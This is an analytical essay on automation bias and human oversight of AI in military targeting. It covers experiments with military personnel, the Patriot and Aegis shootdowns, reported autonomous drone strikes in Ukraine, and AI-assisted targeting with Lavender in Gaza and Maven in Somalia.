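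The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants always had to give an answer of their own and the round ended when no advice came. They also answered before seeing any advice, whereas the analyst with the pipe truck sees the yellow box at once. Committing to an answer first may have made it easier for participants to resist a wrong suggestion.

### Approving a strike

The strongest evidence of aversion among serving personnel comes from Israel. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, asked whether people would defer more to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or rely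 more on human assessments because they worried about AI's limits and who would be accountable.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the fear of automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence, but he also warns against reading too much into a single study.

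Preferring intelligence from a human analyst is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable. An officer who has seen no record of the software's accuracy has some reason to hesitate before a strike that could kill many civilians, especially since the officer could question the analyst about the evidence. The result is strong evidence that the participants did not automatically defer to AI in this setting, but weaker evidence that they trusted the software too little.

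"Explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information closed the gap between AI and human intelligence entirely.

But the outcome he describes is approval of strikes, and more approvals don't necessarily mean people catch more errors. Suppose officers review 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong.

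| | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Explanation that helps officers judge | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Explanation that only reassures them | 60 | 15 | 75 |

Both explanations raise approvals from 60 to 75. The helpful one halves the number of wrong strikes, while the reassuring one increases it by half. A researcher who recorded only approvals could not tell them apart. To find out which effect an explanation has, researchers need to include recommendations they know are wrong and count how often people approve them.

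Surveys of trust have a similar limit. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. He varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technologies, including how forces used them, for what outcomes and with what oversight (*Trust but Verify*, Modern War Institute). *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that technical, operational and oversight considerations all shaped the officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. Their answers don't show whether they would notice when a system they trusted was wrong.

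### Labels on a gunsight

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the Australian team of Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested labels in a setting closer to a firefight. They had 81 trainee officers play a gunner with a remotely controlled weapon, who had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission in an area where civilians also carried weapons. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, aimed with a mouse, and clicked to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

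In half the clips, a person came out of a cabin holding a rifle or a camera. In the other half, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels, which could be right or wrong, that imitated the output of Athena AI, a commercial program that puts a box around an object and names it. Other clips had no labels.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the longer report of the experiment, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues explain that the first 54 trainees saw clear footage. The team suspected that these trainees could see too well to need help, so it darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect. In one comparison using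 the blurred footage, trainees did slightly better with wrong labels (72 per cent correct) than with right ones (69 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance.

The trainees could have benefited from advice, because many of them mistook the camera, which had an unusual shape, for a weapon. For clear footage of a person in military clothing, the team's statistical model estimated a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision if the person held a rifle, but only 32 per cent if he held the camera, meaning that about two thirds of the trainees would have shot him. With blurred footage, the estimate for the camera fell to 20 per cent. At least with the camera, these estimates suggest that the trainees were too ready to shoot, whereas the longer report suggests that participants tended to hesitate.

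Most trainees were confident they had decided correctly, even when they were wrong. They were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage. After clear clips with correct labels, about 52 per cent said the labels had no effect on their decision and 19 per cent said the effect was negative. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think some of the 19 per cent had misread the scene and therefore felt the label hindered them.

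This could be an example of harmful under-reliance, because the trainees trusted their own eyes, which misled them about the camera, and made little use of labels that were sometimes right. But the researchers had told them that the labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues think this may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. The statistical model also estimated the labels' average effect over all the objects in each set of clips, so a benefit that occurred only with the camera might not have shown up.

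The sample was also small. In one set of blurred clips, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with wrong labels and 70 per cent with none. That gap is large and implausibly favours wrong labels, yet it wasn't statistically significant. An experiment this noisy can't rule out a moderate effect from labels, good or bad.

The trainees could also watch the person's hands and wait for him to aim, while the analyst has only an overhead view of some tubes. People may rely more on advice when the image leaves them unsure. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated such a task, asking participants to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty with advice from a robot. They reported overtrust in two experiments. In the first, it made no difference whether the robot was in the room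 or on a screen.

### When the adviser is nearly always right

The accuracy of the advice may explain much of the apparent conflict between studies. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity*, which found that people made significantly more automation errors when their aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports the concern that reviewers stop checking very reliable software.

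The AI adviser in the aircraft experiments was right about half the time, at random, so its advice on a choice between friend and enemy contained no useful information. A cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time alone would have fallen to about 50 per cent by always following it. Ignoring such an adviser is the best policy, even though it means rejecting some correct answers. Half the labels in the Australian experiment were also wrong by design. None of these experiments shows what the same people would do with software that is right 95 or 99 per cent of the time.

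The cadets may not have worked out how bad the adviser was, since they got no feedback after the practice rounds. The researchers had also described some of the advisers as extensively tested. But the cadets could check the easier images against the guide, and a few obviously wrong suggestions may have been enough to make them distrust the adviser.

Medical studies help fill the gap on errors of omission. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns of mistakes in prescriptions. Participants acted on some incorrect alerts and missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, but they made far fewer errors when it correctly warned them. If targeting works the same way, an analyst with a good classifier would find more launchers overall but might overlook one under a tarpaulin because the classifier hadn't marked it.

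It is less clear whether being busy makes people rely more on software. In the prescribing study, neither harder tasks nor interruptions affected the number of automation errors, contrary to the study's hypothesis. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on medical AI, says people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift. Both could be right, since a short experiment may not reproduce the tiredness of a long shift. Together, they are a reason not to assume that every distraction will make an analyst approve more bad targets.

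### From ten decisions to a thousand

An experiment with ten or twelve decisions mostly measures how people first react to an adviser, while the fear of rubber-stamping is about what they do after hundreds of decisions. Staff working at the pace of the Iran war's first day could quickly build up a long history of using their software.

A simple model shows how a sceptical analyst could come to trust the software too much. Suppose she starts out as doubtful as if she had seen it get three boxes out of five right, and then updates her estimate after each new box:

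estimated accuracy = (3 + apparent successes) / (5 + boxes reviewed)

At first she estimates that the software is 60 per cent accurate. She then reviews 95 boxes, of which 76 are right and 19 are wrong, so its real accuracy is 80 per cent. But 15 of the 19 errors look like successes, because nobody inspects the wrecks. She therefore counts 91 successes and raises her estimate to 94 per cent.

This analyst would probably look too cautious if she were tested on her first ten boxes. After a hundred, she would expect about one error in 17, when the real figure was one in five. The published experiments mostly tested people before they had a chance to develop the habit of approving the machine's advice without checking it, so the results don't contradict the fear that people will do this.

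People in an experiment also know that nobody will die and that somebody is studying their choices. A commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether being watched had changed how the Israeli participants behaved. It may have made them more careful. In combat, the risk to civilians might make people hesitate, as it did in the Israeli experiment, but they might also shoot sooner to protect their comrades.

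The experiments also usually told participants whether advice came from AI or a person, which real users may not know. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior Israeli leaders didn't indicate how the intelligence in them was derived. A commander who distrusts AI may therefore approve its recommendation if it reaches him through several offices as an ordinary intelligence report, because he thinks he is reading an analyst's judgement.

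### Orders and quotas

An individual's trust may matter little if someone else has decided how much weight to give the machine. Suppose a commander orders his staff to approve every target the machine scores above 0.90 unless they can prove within a minute that it is wrong. An analyst who merely thinks the pipe truck looks odd has to approve it, whatever she thinks of AI. A quota could have the same effect. If she must approve 50 targets in a shift and finds only 40 convincing, she will have to approve ten that she doubts.

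Kahn and colleagues argue that if an organisation's standard procedures instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation's decisions, not from the operators' automation bias. They suggest studying this through laboratory experiments with teams. Researchers could, for example, give only some teams a quota and compare how many known errors each team approved. The same issue arises in field reports from Gaza, because a very quick approval could reflect an analyst's trust, a commander's rule or both.

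Legal scholars who worry about rubber-stamping are therefore partly right to look beyond one user's psychology. An army could have thoroughly sceptical analysts and still run a process in which their scepticism has little effect. Better training for the analysts might help if the problem were automation bias, but it would not fix that process.

Scepticism about individual targets also doesn't limit how many the software generates. Shereshevsky thinks the growing number of targets is a more profound risk than automation bias, though he says his argument is theoretical. In his example, a human process finds 100 legitimate targets a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Armies often leave lawful targets alone, partly because they can't attack them all. He and Yuval Shany, a legal scholar, argue that AI weakens this restraint.

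Sceptical reviewers can also approve more wrong strikes than trusting ones if the AI generates many more targets. Suppose trusting reviewers approve 95 of the 100 human-generated targets, and 10 per cent of those approvals are wrong. That makes about 10 wrong strikes a year. More sceptical reviewers reject 40 per cent of the AI's 18,250 targets and approve 10,950. Even if their scepticism halves the share of wrong approvals to 5 per cent, they approve about 550 wrong strikes a year.

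## What has gone wrong when weapons fired with little or no human approval?

Air-defence crews relied on machines in combat long before researchers showed cadets pictures of aircraft. US crews have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft with Patriot and Aegis, which can both fire automatically while a crew supervises. In 2026, reports from Ukraine described two attacks in which drones apparently selected their own targets.

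### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a US Patriot battery detected it. The battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot crews were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence role. But they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

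The Patriot crew could not see the aircraft itself. Patriot's control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explained. The system can send an aircraft a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), but the Tornado didn't reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, a British inquiry later found, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

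Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed in early April.

A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley says investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. He either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy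 F-18 and killed its pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

The two accounts of the machine's error differ slightly. The Defense Science Board describes software that classified a real aircraft as a ballistic missile, while Hawley describes a false track. The board warns in its public summary, which draws on a classified report, that investigators often lacked the data to determine exact causes.

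### How often Patriot was wrong

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries shot down two of its aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. But the batteries engaged only 11 targets, nine Iraqi missiles and the two aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable.

A low error rate produced a large share of wrong targets because real targets were so scarce, as with the rare launchers among thousands of trucks. To keep mistakes to 1 per cent of engagements with the same nine missiles, the batteries could have shot down no more than one aircraft in about 450,000 sorties.

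Patriot also engaged nine Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or killed coalition troops. A rule that made crews check every target slowly might have saved the three airmen, but it might also have let a missile through, and commanders feared that Iraq's missiles carried chemical warheads.

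### A mode designed for nuclear war

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle once someone allowed it to start. That was a reasonable design for a nuclear war, when hesitation could lead to the loss of a city and few friendly aircraft would be flying that high.

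Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace. Early studies that Hawley worked on found its rules too "brittle" for ordinary air defence, meaning they were unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses, but no crew shot down a friendly aircraft. He says the Army came home complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the problems of automated air defence and argued for caution, without success. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

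Hawley had warned the Army beforehand, so he has some motive to see the accidents as proof that he was right. But the Defense Science Board independently reached a similar conclusion. It found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

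The crews had also lost practice at telling aircraft apart. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic "have atrophied". After the shootdowns, the general in charge of air-defence training asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

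More scepticism would have helped only if the crews had something to check the software against. The Defense Science Board found that the IFF equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Data links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships were also inadequate, so a battery could be "very much alone". Even its closest link, to its battalion headquarters, was sometimes weak. A crew member who doubted the missile icon in March 2003 would have had a minute to check it, with no reply from the aircraft and few other sources of information.

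The board recommended giving operators more control, along with better friend-or-foe identification, better data links and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The last three would provide independent evidence. A corridor, for example, would have given a crew reason to doubt that an object on a known return route was a missile.

### The airliner that Aegis tracked correctly

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that the ship's Aegis system worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew instead reported a descending military aircraft, took it for an Iranian fighter about to attack, and fired. All 290 people on board the airliner died about seven minutes after take-off.

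Navy investigators discovered the error because Aegis had recorded the airliner's course and altitude, which they could compare with what the crew remembered and had reported to each other.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. A report of a descending fighter fitted what they expected, although their own ship's data contradicted it.

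Several members of this crew apparently misread or misremembered the machine's information. Kahn and her co-authors describe the crew's behavior as a bias against the automation, but they also say that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". Algorithm aversion may not explain the error, because people have to take in a machine's advice before they can reject it. The displays made such mistakes easier to make. An operator had to read an aircraft's altitude as a number on a small screen and compare it with earlier numbers to work out whether the aircraft was climbing.

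Designers therefore share some of the responsibility for a failure that looks purely human. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdown to support a theory that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. After the USS John McCain's collision in 2017, a Navy review quoted in the paper criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on trained operators.

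The correct data also don't prove that Aegis would have held its fire in automatic mode. In that mode it fires at anything within the limits the crew has set on things like location and speed. Whether Flight 655 would have fallen within those limits depends on how the crew had set them.

### Army practice and Navy practice

Patriot and Aegis work in very similar ways. With either system, people can identify targets themselves, have the system identify targets while they decide whether to fire, or let it fire automatically unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how much depends on the organisation that uses the machine.

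| | Army, with Patriot | Navy, with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred practice | Automatic engagement by default | Several sailors help to identify each track, and can do so even in automatic mode |
| Training | Repeated drills and trust in the software | Warnings that parts of the system may fail |
| Machine's output in the accidents | Friendly aircraft reported as missiles | Civilian aircraft, climbing |
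| What the crew did | Approved a launch, or unintentionally allowed one | Reported a descending military aircraft and fired |
| Deaths | 3 | 290 |

According to Kahn and colleagues, the Patriot system was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed the wrong target. This presumably describes the Tornado, since Hawley says the batteries were in automatic mode when they shot down the F-18. The crew was in principle in the loop, but they had a minute to decide, only an icon to go on, and years of training to react quickly, so their approval added very little to the software's decision.

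The Navy's approach has its own weakness. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get other aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. If time was short and no correct reply came, they were to assume the contact was an enemy. A crew that followed this rule would endanger a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder as much as the Patriot battery endangered the Tornado.

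The comparison is useful but rests on very little evidence. The manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned. The two services also faced different threats, and three shootdowns are far too few to establish which approach is safer. They do count against always trusting the machine, since crews that trusted it killed three people when it was wrong. They also count against always relying on human judgement, since the Vincennes crew did so and killed 290 people when the machine was right.

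### Why jamming leads to autonomy

Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes mainly because missiles are fast. Drones are much slower, and the main pressure to automate them comes from jamming.

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link that carries the pilot's commands to it and its video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so that the drone can't pick out the commands. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the pilot and the jammer transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal is stronger at the drone by a factor of

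(distance to pilot / distance to jammer)²

When the drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer beside the target, the noise is 400 times (20²) as strong as the commands. Directional antennas and rapid frequency changes reduce the jammer's advantage, but it still grows as the drone approaches. Hills and buildings may also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control in the last part of the attack.

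Engineers first automated only the steering toward a chosen target. The pilot picks the target while the link to the drone still works, and machine vision keeps the drone pointed at it. The Russian news site Meduza notes that, until recently, this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in either side's attack drones. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* similarly describes earlier drones that could navigate alone and continue under jamming once a person had chosen the target.

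That solution fails if jamming begins before the pilot can see a target. If software chooses the target, the drone needs no link at all. It can then fly without transmitting, so the enemy cannot jam its controls or detect it by its radio signals.

Drones can operate under jamming without autonomy. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands where radio is jammed. But the cable limits range and can snag or break, and each drone still needs its own pilot.

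Russia and Ukraine have both tried more autonomous weapons. According to Meduza, Ukraine said Russia had been testing AI drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody had reported deaths from the Crimean tests by late August.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The first of the two reported drone cases became public on 10 June 2026, about two years after it happened, in a New Scientist article listed by the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

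Kokhanovskyy said that Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 and switched them to a "Terminator mode", in which they searched a set area and attacked what they found there. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around the middle of that year. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the drones killed at least two soldiers, and *Ukraine* (Toggweiler) reports that they also destroyed a lorry.

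People still made the important decision of where to send the drones. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. If only enemy soldiers were in the area, choosing the area largely ensured that the targets were lawful. But the procedure he described gave people no way to notice a civilian, a medic or a wounded man there.

The evidence is thin. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the drones had no video feed or other link, so nobody watched through their cameras as they chose their targets. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, so he has an interest in showing that they work. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the story as an arms maker's claim, and Small Wars Journal says it would be the first publicly reported case of its kind "if confirmed".

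A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that any of them had killed someone while choosing its own target.

Kokhanovskyy's account doesn't describe an error. The drones plausibly found two soldiers and a military lorry, as intended. But he said his company had not repeated the trial, and even complete records of one attack by ten drones would show little about how often they make mistakes.

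### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is physical evidence for the second case. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone shaped like a small aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had chosen its final target itself.

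According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and other summaries of that report, operators sent the drone towards the petrol station. On the final approach, software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks was to pick the exact point of attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The drone had no link, so no operator could have corrected its course.

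Meduza lists the observations by Ukrainian officers and experts behind the claim that the drone was autonomous. The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals. Wreckage of this type of drone contained cameras but no antennas for a link to an operator. It also contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software.

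The computers were not encrypted, so the experts could read their contents. They found pictures of the terrain, which the drones could use to navigate, and code that listed the kinds of objects to attack. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the computers were its products.

Together, these observations make autonomy the most likely explanation. A missing antenna alone could mean that a drone was flying to fixed coordinates, but it wouldn't then need software that recognises propane tanks.

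Some of the evidence is less direct. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not include pictures of the one that killed the three civilians. The wreckage and the reading of the code both came from Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Nvidia confirmed what the hardware was, but that does not show what the software did on 6 July. Even if the fatal drone carried the same code, the code would only show what the drone could attack, and we still would not know what it had selected when it hit the wall.

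Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, puts it more broadly, saying experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's version is safer because earlier Russian drones may have killed people autonomously without leaving enough evidence to show it.

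According to the published account, the three people died when the drone hit a building on its way to a target that humans had broadly chosen for it, not because software mistook them for something else. A human pilot can also crash into a building, but a pilot with a working link might have seen the building or the people below and turned away.

An accurate hit might have been no better, since exploding propane tanks could also have killed people nearby. The operators had picked a petrol station in a city and sent an experimental weapon to it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that they chose "a target category, not a victim". That makes it harder to say whether anyone intended these deaths, but people still chose the petrol station.

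### What a destroyed drone leaves behind

An attack drone's computer uses camera images to pick a target and steer towards it. If the drone has no data link, the only copy of those images is on board, and the exploding warhead usually destroys the computer. The remains lie on ground the enemy holds, so the people who launched the drone can't examine them. They may know that it exploded but not whether its software identified the object correctly.

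Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes this point about missions under jamming, where he says nobody can verify what the drones saw or targeted, even afterwards. His claim is slightly too strong, because a second drone could film the attack, or someone might recover a memory chip. But outside footage would show only what the drone hit, so investigators would still have to guess whether it had aimed at that object, aimed at something else and missed, or mistaken the object for a different one.

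The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were unusually lucky because some of the drones had failed to explode and were largely intact, they had fallen in a city that Ukraine controlled, and their makers had not encrypted the computers. Better fuses and ordinary encryption would have removed most of this evidence. The best information about how the weapon works comes from drones that fail, because a drone that works properly destroys the record of what it attacked and why.

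In the Patriot and Aegis cases, the launch equipment and the crews survived, and investigators could question the crews and examine the data. The victims of the Patriot shootdowns were American and British, so their governments wanted answers. Even so, the Defense Science Board could not always establish what had failed.

### Five incidents and no error rate

This section covers only five incidents. People approved the launch in two of them, the Tornado and the Iranian airliner. The F-18 was destroyed after an order that its sender did not mean as permission to fire. Nobody approved the final target in the two Ukrainian cases, but one of those is an unconfirmed claim with no reported error.

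Other lists also consist mostly of cases in which humans made the decision. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the Patriot and Vincennes cases and two more airliners that missile crews shot down, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020. Those two shootdowns and that of Flight 655 killed more than 750 people in total, far more than the documented deaths from weapons that selected their own targets.

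That comparison is weak evidence about which kind of weapon is safer, because militaries have used crewed air defences for decades. AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) reported in November that AI-driven autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread use, although analysts said Russia had deployed them in Ukraine and the United States in Iran.

Calculating an error rate also requires knowing how many times a weapon could have gone wrong. Of these cases, only Patriot in 2003 has even a rough figure, 41,000 sorties. If each sortie carried the same small, independent risk, two shootdowns would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 170,000 and one in 5,700. But the batteries shared software and training, so the risks were not independent and the true uncertainty is larger. For the drones, there is no public count of flights, correct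 attacks or failures.

None of the five incidents is a confirmed case of a trained image classifier attacking the wrong kind of object. Patriot used written rules instead of a trained classifier, the Aegis data were correct, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall. Such errors may be rare so far because few of these weapons are in use. Others may have gone unconfirmed because the explosion destroyed the computer and nobody on the other side could show what the drone had been targeting.

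## Did human reviewers catch the errors in AI-assisted targeting?

Unlike a drone that picks its own targets, a decision-support system is supposed to give people a chance to reject a target, because a person approves each one before anyone fires. In 2026, someone found an error in a report about a Chinese ship, but only after US aircraft had taken off to intercept the ship. Nobody stopped the missiles that hit a school in Minab, Iran, even though staff had reportedly seen warnings that their information was old. In Gaza, Israeli officers described checks too brief to catch many mistakes. In Somalia, the public record doesn't show which strikes used AI.

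Much of the evidence comes from officers and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The satellite images of Minab and the names of the people who died there are stronger evidence.

### Ten per cent of the people Lavender marked

The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published the main account of Lavender in April 2024, after interviewing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored nearly everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people.

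Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, sums up the magazine's finding as errors "as much as 10% of the time", a phrase that does not specify what the 10 per cent is a share of. According to the magazine, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged that about 90 per cent were connected to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists, about two weeks into the war.

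The 10 per cent is therefore the share of marked people whom Lavender should not have marked. The share of strikes that hit the wrong person could be higher or lower, as could the share of the dead who were civilians. The figure also leaves out any militants the system missed.

If the same 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700. A sample of 400 would leave a margin of error of plus or minus three percentage points or so, so the true number could be between about 2,600 and 4,800. But the rate may not have held, because one officer said the number of people marked kept changing with the score the army required. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly, and a looser one adds 17,000 people with lower scores, 30 per cent of them wrongly. The list then contains 7,100 wrong names, or 19 per cent. Officers who remember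 the test would still expect 10 per cent.

The result also depended on whom the checkers counted as a militant. One source complained that the people who trained Lavender had applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defence workers. If the checkers used the term as loosely, they would have marked Lavender correct when it identified a civil defence worker as a militant.

### What an officer can check in 20 seconds

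The officers said they usually spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. They assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake by the machine. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with 7,400 hours at 12 minutes a name.

Checking a person's sex catches very few errors. If men made up 95 per cent of the 3,700 people wrongly marked, the check would remove the other 185 and leave 3,515 men on the list. A reviewer could not use it to distinguish a fighter from a policeman, or from a man who had bought a fighter's old phone.

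The Israeli military disputes this account. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Guardian then reported that, in a 2023 lecture, an Israeli intelligence commander had described a machine-learning tool for finding members of Hamas. That makes the military's denial about using AI hard to accept as it stands. However, the commander was talking about an operation in 2021, so his lecture is not evidence of how carefully officers checked names in the later war, and the only support for the 20-second figure is the officers' own testimony.

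### Civilian deaths that commanders accepted

Even a perfect check of the names would have prevented only some of the civilian deaths. The magazine's sources said commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules but said its forces followed the law.

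Such a threshold can affect the number of civilian deaths more than identification errors do. Suppose an army attacks 100 people in their homes, ten of whom it has wrongly identified, and each attack also kills ten bystanders. The attacks kill 1,010 civilians, made up of 1,000 bystanders and the ten misidentified people. A reviewer who caught all ten errors would prevent 110 of these deaths, or about 11 per cent. The other 900 people would die in attacks on correctly identified militants. If commanders instead refused any attack likely to kill more than two bystanders, they would prevent most of the deaths without improving identification.

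This counts against treating Lavender as the main cause of the civilian deaths, but the software may still have contributed to them. A list of 37,000 names gives commanders far more homes to attack than a list of a few hundred, which multiplies the effect of the number of deaths accepted per attack. The Israeli personnel who preferred human intelligence in experiments were not working through such a list under such an order, so their caution is weak evidence about approvals in Gaza.

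### Somalia after Maven arrived

Lavender's critics can cite testimony from people who used it, but outsiders studying the early use of Maven have mostly had to infer its effects from the number of civilians harmed. Shabibi (2026) did this for Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept. Maven reached Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi reports that its introduction coincided with more civilian harm and finds no evidence that the software reduced harm.

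The number of US strikes that used Maven is still classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. Comparing strikes before and after Maven arrived is a poor substitute, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before it arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. US Africa Command announced 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Even if the average strike did as much harm in 2019 as in 2017, the total harm would have risen by 80 per cent.

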